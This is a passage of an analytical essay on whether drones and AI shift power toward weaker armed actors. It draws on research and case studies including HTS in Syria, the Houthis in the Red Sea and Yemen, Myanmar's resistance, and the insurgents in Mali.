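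Calcara and colleagues answered part of this objection in July 2022. They argued that a cheap drone needs better technology to survive in defended airspace, which makes it more expensive, and that guns, jammers and shoulder-fired missiles can stop many drones at modest cost. They accepted that swarms might one day overwhelm air defences, but added that AI and better data also help the defender, so researchers should investigate the outcome rather than assume it.

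The point about cost now looks weak. Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* (2026) puts the price of a terminal guidance module at $150 to $620, so a drone can resist jamming in its final approach and still be cheap. The expectation that weaker sides would not turn to drones has also proved wrong for small drones. Ukraine has made them central to its defence, and hundreds of armed groups have tried them.

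The idea of a competition between hiders and finders has held up better. Soldiers in Ukraine hide from small drones under nets and in cellars, and drone pilots hide because the enemy hunts them. Skill still matters a great deal in this version, but most of the equipment is cheap, so there is less reason to expect the richer side to win.

### Which armed groups take up drones, and which can use them

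Many armed groups had no drones even when anyone could buy one. Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, surveyed how groups used them and concluded that adoption depended on the setting of the conflict, the group's aims and its capacity. For example, a group that besieges army bases may gain much more from a camera in the air than one that plants roadside bombs in a region it knows well.

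Chávez and Swed tested such explanations statistically, using data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. A group's ties to other groups were the best predictor of whether it adopted drones. Groups were also more likely to adopt drones if they were sponsored by Iran, had a record of intensive attacks, or were involved in the drug trade. The importance of ties fits the story of al-Qaeda's visit to Hezbollah, because allies can pass on practical knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Ties may matter less now that groups can also learn online.

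Chávez and Swed measured drone adoption, not success in battle. Their results support the claim that connections help groups get drones, but don't show whether well-connected groups win more with them.

Stephen Biddle's *Nonstate Warfare* (2021) is more useful on that point, although it covers how armed groups fight in general. Biddle, whose earlier work on land warfare inspired the hider-finder theory, places fighting methods on a scale. Guerrillas who hide among civilians and give up ground are at one end, and conventional forces that mass to take and hold ground are at the other. Modern firepower makes both extremes less effective, so the best method usually lies in between, with small units that use cover but still defend positions.

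Biddle argues that a group's internal politics, more than its weapons, determine whether it can fight this way. The group needs institutions that don't depend on one leader's personal followers, and its members must believe that the stakes justify the sacrifices. Hezbollah met these conditions in 2006 and defended villages in southern Lebanon against the Israeli army. The Mahdi Army, a Shia militia in Iraq, had much weaker institutions and fought far less skilfully. If Biddle is right, drones should help a group like Hezbollah hold ground, but a group like the Mahdi Army would mostly use them to hurt its enemies.

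### Governments that bought an air force

A growing number of African governments have bought large armed drones. According to Brendon Cannon, who studied drone use in sub-Saharan Africa with Rossiter, a TB2 drone costs roughly $5 million, and some sources estimate that Türkiye has sold 40 of them to more than ten African countries since 2019.

*The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025) argues that such drones give a government a clear strategic advantage only when the enemy has neither drones nor the means to shoot them down, fights in the open, and operates in terrain with few places to hide. These conditions rarely occur together. In Mali, for instance, the insurgents disperse and avoid pitched battles.

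Chad comes closest to replacing a foreign protector's forces with its own drones. Its rebels have no state sponsor and attack from neighbouring countries in columns of vehicles, often across open desert. They reached the capital in 2006 and 2008, French jets stopped them in 2019, and President Idriss Déby died fighting another column in 2021. Chad acquired Turkish drones in mid-2023 and decided in late 2024 to end the French military presence. That is a real gain in power for a poor state, even though Chad now depends on other foreign suppliers. However, striking rebel bases in Libya is a much easier test of the drones than stopping a column on its way to the capital.

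In Sudan both sides had foreign help, but the army had better drones and used them more. Kurtz and colleagues cite a count of 373 drone strikes by the army up to January 2025 and 31 by the Rapid Support Forces. The Rapid Support Forces' leader blamed Iranian drones for the loss of the city of Wad Madani. The army's advantage is hard to reconcile with the view of Schwartz and colleagues that drones made the war more even. However, the Rapid Support Forces were only beginning to acquire large drones at the end of 2024, so the balance may have changed since.

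Cannon says in *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* (allAfrica, 2025) that armed drones bring tactical gains but rarely victory, mainly because of distance, weather and poor support on the ground. Ethiopia had to move its TB2s about 300 kilometres north before they could reach targets in Tigray, whereas no part of Nagorno-Karabakh is more than 70 kilometres from Azerbaijani territory. Burkina Faso lost one of its five TB2s in a crash in 2023. A Nigerian strike the same year killed about 85 civilians because someone had supplied the wrong coordinates.

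Cannon disagrees with Kurtz and colleagues about where drones work best. Cannon thinks they suit irregular wars, where they can pick off convoys and small groups, and are much less decisive against massed troops. Kurtz and colleagues think the opposite, because massed troops cannot hide as guerrillas can. The war in Ethiopia fits their view better. Drones seem to have helped the government turn back the Tigrayan forces in 2021, as they advanced over fairly flat ground with long supply lines. But the government halted its counter-offensive at the border of Tigray, where its enemies could have returned to guerrilla war in the mountains. Both accounts find that governments with drones still need ground forces to control territory.

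### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

The case of the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) suggests that armed groups can do more than hurt their opponents. HTS made its own drones in Idlib, in north-western Syria, and had a drone unit, the Shaheen Brigades. On 27 November 2024 it led an offensive out of Idlib that took most of Aleppo within about three days. President Bashar al-Assad fled Damascus on 8 December.

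The drones helped, particularly in the first days, when HTS used them to watch Syrian positions and to strike vehicles and commanders behind the front. The Washington Post reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones a few weeks earlier, but Western intelligence sources thought this aid had played only a modest role.

HTS had also spent years organising. It had defeated or absorbed most of its rivals in Idlib, set up a civilian administration that collected taxes, and used the truce that began in March 2020 to train its fighters and unify their command. This is close to what Biddle's theory requires of a group that wants to take and hold cities.

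Assad, meanwhile, had lost much of his support. Russia and Iran had rescued his government from near collapse earlier in the war. By late 2024 Russia was occupied in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, and many Syrian conscripts were poor, demoralised and unwilling to fight. Rebels in southern Syria, who had nothing like HTS's drone programme, overran Daraa and entered Damascus within days. That suggests the army would have been in serious trouble even if HTS had had no drones.

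No one can measure these causes separately, because HTS had better drones, a better organisation and a weaker enemy in 2024 than in 2020. Most plausibly, the weakness of Assad's army and allies made victory possible, organisation allowed HTS to exploit that weakness, and drones made the first breakthrough faster and with fewer losses. This strengthens the case for organisation and support, but it also shows that a strong state's support for its client can disappear quickly.

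### Would more capable AI favour the great powers?

Some people expect AI to give the advantage back to the strongest states. Carnegie AI Safety describes a future in which drones carry a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and plan whole missions themselves. Their plans would be only as good as the information they received, and the United States and China have far more satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply it. The American military's Maven system, for example, drew on 179 live data feeds in 2024. With that information, the essay suggests, drones already circling over enemy territory could strike a new target within minutes instead of hours.

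The essay is speculative, but part of its argument has a firmer basis in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay. They treat AI as an easy way to make predictions, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. As predictions become easier to make, the other things a decision requires become more valuable, above all good data and sound human judgement about what to do. Great powers usually have more data, though not always better judgement. They also have the computing power to train the largest models and to process information from thousands of sensors at once.

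However, AI software is easy to copy, as Kreps noted. This now includes capable language models, the smaller of which run on cheap hardware. A program that recognises trucks can watch a single road without a satellite. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that AI, along with better robotics and sensors, will let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence effectively and from a distance. In the interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz also doubts that one breakthrough will put any country permanently ahead. He expects the quality of a military's AI models to matter less than how well it uses them.

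Both sides may be right about different tasks. Finding mobile missile launchers across a country the size of Iran takes satellites, aircraft and a lot of computing, and more capable AI would probably widen the great powers' lead in that task. Ambushing a convoy on a known road, however, takes only a few drones, a downloaded program and someone who knows when the trucks will leave.

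## What the campaigns in the Red Sea, Myanmar and Mali show

Both sides of the debate accept that a group with a few cheap drones can ambush a convoy, but they disagree about whether it can achieve anything larger. The Houthis in Yemen offer the best evidence on whether a weaker actor can do more than hurt its opponent. The war in Myanmar shows how long a lead in drones can last, and the insurgency in Mali shows how much a group can achieve without a state's support. None of these actors relied on drones alone, so other causes could explain much of what happened.

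### The Houthis and Saudi Arabia

The Houthis are an armed movement that seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and has governed much of the north since. They fought the internationally recognised government and a Saudi-led coalition until a truce in 2022. ACLED's *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025) gives an estimate of about 350,000 Houthi fighters. A force of that size makes the movement more like a poor state than like the small armed groups that fly quadcopters elsewhere.

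In December 2021 the coalition said that the Houthis had fired 430 ballistic missiles and 851 drones at Saudi Arabia since 2015, killing 59 civilians. The most damaging attack on Saudi Arabia, at the Abqaiq oil plant in September 2019, temporarily cut the country's oil output by about half. The Houthis claimed it, but United Nations investigators concluded that they were probably not responsible, and the United States blamed Iran. The threat to its oil plants gave Saudi Arabia one reason to accept the truce. Another was that seven years of bombing had failed to drive the Houthis out of Sanaa.

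Iran supplied much of the Houthis' technology. The UN's expert panel on Yemen reported in January 2018 that the Houthi missile remnants and drones it had examined were of Iranian origin. The Houthis have since learned to build many drones themselves, though they still depend on Iran for expert advice and parts they cannot make. HCSS's *The Houthi Threat in the Broader Red Sea* (2025) describes growing, profit-driven cooperation between the Houthis and other armed groups around the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, which may eventually reduce their dependence on Iran.

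### Why the ships left the Red Sea

In November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, the Houthis hijacked the cargo ship Galaxy Leader and began attacking others. They said they were targeting ships linked to Israel, and later to the United States and Britain. ACLED found that only 17 per cent of the ships they attacked had a publicly known link to any of the three. By June 2025 the Houthis had launched more than 520 attacks, including 155 strikes on Israeli territory, and had targeted at least 176 ships.

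Most Houthi attacks on ships failed. According to *Houthis Turn Rarely Effective Strikes into Strategic Success* (2024), by the Washington think tank JINSA, the Houthis had launched more than 200 attacks by June 2024, hitting 36 ships and sinking two. They sank two more within a few days in July 2025.

Aerial drones played little part in sinking the ships. A ballistic missile crippled the first, the Rubymar, and a drone boat carrying explosives sank the second, the Tutor. In July 2025 the Houthis combined missiles and drone boats with gunmen in small craft. Missiles made up about half of the weapons they launched in June 2024, when JINSA counted 16 ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles, 12 aerial drones and six drone boats. Most of the weapons that navies intercepted were aerial drones. Yemen Shabab, a Yemeni news outlet, cites International Institute for Strategic Studies figures on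 150 interceptions between November 2023 and August 2024. These involved 309 weapons, including 229 aerial drones, 43 drone boats and 30 ballistic missiles. The aerial drones may still have helped the Houthis by using up expensive interceptors and adding to the attacks that worried shipowners and insurers.

The Houthi campaign had a much larger effect on trade than on ships. Before the crisis, more than 2,100 ships a month passed through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. From February to August 2024 the average was about 850, a fall of roughly 60 per cent. Even in June 2024, the most intense month of that period, the Houthis attacked fewer than one in twenty of the ships that passed.

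ACLED shows that insurance explains much of the difference. Traffic held steady for a month after the hijacking. Then, on 18 December 2023, the Joint War Committee, which advises London's marine insurers, enlarged the area of the Red Sea it considered high-risk. Traffic dropped suddenly, and the price of war-risk insurance rose by 900 per cent in the following weeks. After that, the number of attacks had little effect on the number of ships. Traffic stayed low even after the Houthis stopped attacking commercial ships in December 2024, partly because insurers want two or three months of calm before they lower their prices.

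The Red Sea campaign achieved partial denial, which is more than harassment. It worked because merchant ships could go around Africa and their owners had no military reason to risk the Red Sea route. Warships stayed in the Red Sea and shot down most of the weapons fired at them.

The Houthis' political gains are harder to judge. Their stated aim was to stop Israel's war in Gaza, but Israel fought on. They did better against their rivals in the Yemeni government. In May 2024 the government imposed financial restrictions on them, and their attacks on ships rose to record levels in the following weeks. In July the government lifted the restrictions under an agreement brokered by Saudi Arabia, and the attacks paused. The Houthis had also threatened Saudi Arabia directly, which may have mattered more to the Saudis than the attacks on ships.

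### The American campaign of 2025

The United States and Britain began bombing the Houthis in January 2024, at first mainly to destroy launchers that were about to fire. President Trump ordered a much heavier campaign on 15 March 2025. In 51 days, ACLED recorded 461 air strike events and an estimated 515 deaths, compared with 35 deaths in the entire earlier campaign. The 2025 campaign cost about $1 billion in its first few weeks.

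US Central Command said in late April that its strikes had reduced the pace and effectiveness of Houthi attacks, with ballistic missile launches down 69 per cent and one-way drone attacks down 55 per cent (Fabey, *US Central Command reports drop in ballistic missile launches and drone attacks*, in the defence publication Janes). The Houthis still kept firing at Israel, and on 4 May one of their missiles struck the grounds of Israel's main airport. Strikes aimed at Houthi leaders seem to have killed only mid-ranking officers.

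The campaign ended on 6 May, when Oman brokered an agreement that neither side would attack the other. Both sides seem to have exaggerated their success, Trump by saying the Houthis had capitulated and the Houthis by celebrating an American surrender. The Houthis stopped attacking American ships, but they had already halted their Red Sea attacks before the campaign began. The agreement did not cover Israel, and the July sinkings came two months later.

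The Houthis' survival is weak evidence for the power of drones, because they had already survived years of Saudi bombing with the help of mountains, underground stores and tight control over the population. Drones and missiles allowed them to keep hitting back, so the United States had to keep bombing for as long as it wanted to stop the attacks.

### The coast changes hands

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The Houthis threatened to attack ships again but had not done so by mid-March, when Iranian support was weakening and some of Yemen's tribes were restless. In late July they began attacking Saudi Arabia and declared a naval blockade of it, according to the Long War Journal (2026). Anna and Khaled (2026) write in *Yemen risks a return to civil war* that the Houthis wanted to stop Saudi Arabia from shipping by a route that avoids the Strait of Hormuz.

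In early August the Houthis launched about 90 missiles and drones at Mokha, a government-held port near Bab el-Mandeb, and closed it to shipping. They began a ground offensive along the coast on 4 September, and government forces left Mokha at dawn on 10 September without a long battle. In 2017, troops backed by the United Arab Emirates took about 16 days to reach Mokha from the south.

The advance relied on fast armed trucks and made heavy use of drones to observe and attack, according to the defence magazine FW-MAG. Drones probably mattered both in September and earlier. Al Majalla's *Can Yemen's new drone arsenal seriously confront the Houthis?* reports that the Houthis had a near-monopoly on drones for a decade, which let them watch their opponents and strike headquarters far behind the front. The government had recently acquired its own drones, but it still lost the coast.

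*The Seven-Day Lightning Offensive That Changed Yemen's War* (Al-Qadhi, 2026) gives several other causes. The Houthis had prepared for nearly two years and, by their opponents' estimate, mobilised more than 76,000 fighters. Iranian advisers reportedly helped plan the offensive. Government troops also retreated because someone had decided to withdraw them, not simply because they collapsed. Their commander, Tareq Saleh, also blamed Iranian planning (Al-Monitor, 2026), though he had an obvious reason to do so after his defeat.

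In early October the government announced a counteroffensive with 100,000 troops (Ben Ari, 2026, *Yemen government launches major ground offensive as Houthis advance on Taiz*). At first it regained some of the coast (Altman, 2026, *Houthis Lose Ground Along Strategic Bab Al Mandeb Strait In Saudi-Backed Counteroffensive*). But on 15 November government forces announced that they were leaving the strait area to defend Aden, their main base. *Yemeni government force retreats from strait in major setback* (Ghobari, 2026) called this the apparent end of the counteroffensive. By late November the Houthis were about 60 kilometres from Aden. An analyst quoted in *Houthi advance toward Aden threatens Saudi Arabia, global shipping* (The Jerusalem Post) doubted that they would attack the city soon, because they have almost no support there and would lose many fighters in the streets.

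The Houthis can therefore deny a sea route and take ground, which is far more than harassment. They needed a large army, a decade of experience in government and a foreign sponsor to do this. That supports the argument that organisation matters, but it also shows that a movement in one of the world's poorest countries can build that organisation.

### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

Iran disrupted an even more important sea route in 2026. Arab News' *Is a return to civil war in Yemen inevitable?* (2026) reports that the war led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which dramatically affected the world's oil supply. Iran is in a stronger position than the Houthis because it is a state with its own arms industry, it controls the strait's northern shore, and most ships in the Persian Gulf have no other way out. It had also prepared for decades to threaten the strait with mines, missiles and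 fast boats. Drones added a cheap weapon to that arsenal, but Iran could probably have frightened off many tankers without them. The closure did not bring a quick peace, as the war was still escalating in July.

### Myanmar's resistance takes the lead

Myanmar's army seized power from an elected government in February 2021. Its opponents include ethnic armies that had fought it for decades and hundreds of new groups with few weapons. They first attacked with a drone in December 2021. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which draws on 17 interviews with fighters, defectors, journalists and analysts, records more than 2,100 resistance drone strikes since then, in over 600 places. That figure excludes drones used during a battle, which ACLED counts as part of the battle.

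The new groups began with drones made for photography or crop-spraying and later assembled their own from commercial parts. Some specialised, such as Shar Htoo Waw, which trains other groups and gives them materials. The army had jets and helicopters but paid less attention to small drones, and for about three years the weaker side was better at using them.

The lead in drones helped the resistance take ground. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies launched Operation 1027 in northern Shan state, near the Chinese border. A soldier who retreated from one battle described bombs falling from drones "like rain". The resistance captured 28 towns during the campaign, according to ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support*. In Kayah state, drones helped fighters take the town of Shadaw without a firefight or any casualties of their own.

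Experienced infantry and weapons that the new groups lacked also helped the three armies, and many government soldiers were demoralised and deserted when attacked. China is widely thought to have tolerated the offensive at first because it wanted to shut down online scam centres that the military's allies protected.

Well-defended targets were harder to attack. In November 2024 resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and an army base at Meiktila, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. But the attack took almost a year to plan, and the groups lost a dozen drones, including those lost in trials.

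### How the army caught up

The leader of Myanmar's army visited Chinese drone manufacturers in November 2023 and reportedly ordered thousands of parts. Early in 2024 the army formed a drone unit with training support from China and Russia. It also copied the one-way drones that the resistance had long made, and was attacking with its own versions by October 2024. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 570 army drone strikes, which killed at least 191 people, including at least 158 civilians.

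Jammers reduced the resistance's advantage just as much. The army installed them at almost all its major bases. The jammers can block four radio channels at up to a kilometre, while most resistance drones use only three. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. Richer groups such as the Kachin Independence Army could get around it.

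The army also tried to cut off its opponents' supply of drones and parts. In September 2024 it asked China to stop drone parts from reaching them, and it had sellers of such parts in Myanmar arrested. China closed some border crossings, which forced the parts onto longer routes, and Myanmar's currency lost value. A crop-spraying drone that cost $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 in 2025. The resistance could get drones only while its suppliers could bring them across a border, and China, its most important neighbour, had come to favour the army.

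The army then regained several towns, but drones were only one reason. It carried out 1,134 air strikes from January to May 2025, compared with 640 in the same months of 2024 and 197 in 2023. The 2025 figure is about twice the total number of drone strikes recorded for the army by then. The army also began conscription in February 2024 and forced more people into service in 2025, though it remained short of soldiers.

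China's diplomacy may have mattered most. After a ceasefire that China brokered, one of the three armed groups behind Operation 1027 withdrew from Lashio, the largest town the resistance had captured, and escorted government troops into it in April 2025. A second group lost the junction town of Nawnghkio in July, after fighting in which government forces used attack drones heavily. In October the second group also accepted a ceasefire brokered by China and agreed to give up the towns of Mogoke and Mongmit. Drones probably helped the government at Nawnghkio, but they can hardly explain the withdrawal from Lashio.

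By late 2025 the Arakan Army, the third member of the alliance, held almost all of the western state of Rakhine, despite the Myanmar army's new drones and jammers. In Chin state, the army protected its last base in the town of Falam with jammers and constant air strikes, but resistance fighters captured the base with small arms. ACLED judged that the army was still weaker than before Operation 1027, and expected the resistance to return to guerrilla warfare unless its many groups could agree on a common command.

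Myanmar's resistance led the army in drones for about three years. That was long enough for a movement that began with almost no weapons to change the war, and it kept most of the ground it had gained after losing that lead. The army needed foreign equipment and training to catch up, which fits the view that strong states and their clients eventually have the advantage.

### A 30-day course in the Sahara

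Two allied groups fight Mali's military government. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) wants independence for the north, and Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region. The Africa Corps, a force of around 2,500 men under Russia's defence ministry, supports the government.

An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained its members to use drones in 2023, in a 30-day course outside Mali. About ten months later, in July 2024, the group's drone team, Unit 6, used one-way drones for the first time, against Malian and Russian troops at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took part directly in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. But a Ukrainian military intelligence spokesman suggested soon after the battle that the rebels had received useful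 information, and Mali broke off relations with Ukraine over the remark.

If the FLA's account is right, the help was modest compared with what a state can provide. Iran has spent years supplying the Houthis with missiles, parts and advisers, whereas the FLA mentions only a month's training and may well have bought its drones commercially.

JNIM is the better test, because it has no known state sponsor. Its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, was the failed one on a rival militia, at about the time the separatists were on their course. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, and the FLA and its predecessors had carried out another 48, according to ACLED data that Corey-Boulet and colleagues obtained. JNIM mostly drops home-made bombs, but analysts say it used one-way drones much more in 2026. The two groups are allies, so JNIM may have learned from the FLA's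 training, but nobody has established this. It could also have learned from other jihadists or from videos.

JNIM's 187 drone attacks in about 38 months average roughly five a month, far below the Islamic State's rate in early 2017. The count may leave out drones flown during larger battles, but drones still seem to be a small part of what the group does. When it blockaded fuel supplies to the capital, Bamako, from September 2025, it relied mainly on fighters who ambushed tanker trucks.

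### The April offensive and Russia's response

In April 2026 the two groups attacked across the country at the same time. They seized several towns and killed the defence minister at his home near the capital. On 25 April the FLA said it had retaken Kidal, the main town of the far north, which the army and Russian mercenaries had captured in 2023. In one video from the offensive, a drone narrowly misses a jet on an airfield and hits three men whom the insurgents identified as Russians.

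The drones made the government's aircraft and bases less safe. But the attackers also had surprise, an alliance that could strike distant places at the same time, and an enemy with too few troops to defend a country more than twice the size of France. They would probably have taken some of these towns without drones, though perhaps more slowly and with heavier losses.

Russia responded with more air power. Lewis (2026), in *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, reports that the Conflict Insights Group, a US-based research organisation, found that air and drone strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week in the year before the offensive to nearly 16 a week after it. Weekly deaths from the strikes rose from just under 25 to more than 60. These figures cover all air strikes in the country, not only Russian ones. Africa Corps also began using the Lancet,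 a Russian one-way drone that works with a separate surveillance drone, and the group identified at least ten strikes in which it used both.

Russian and Malian forces have since retaken some of the lost territory, but it is unclear how much the strikes contributed. The insurgents still held large areas in November. The Conflict Insights Group also found that Africa Corps strikes were killing more civilians, which it expects to help the jihadists recruit.
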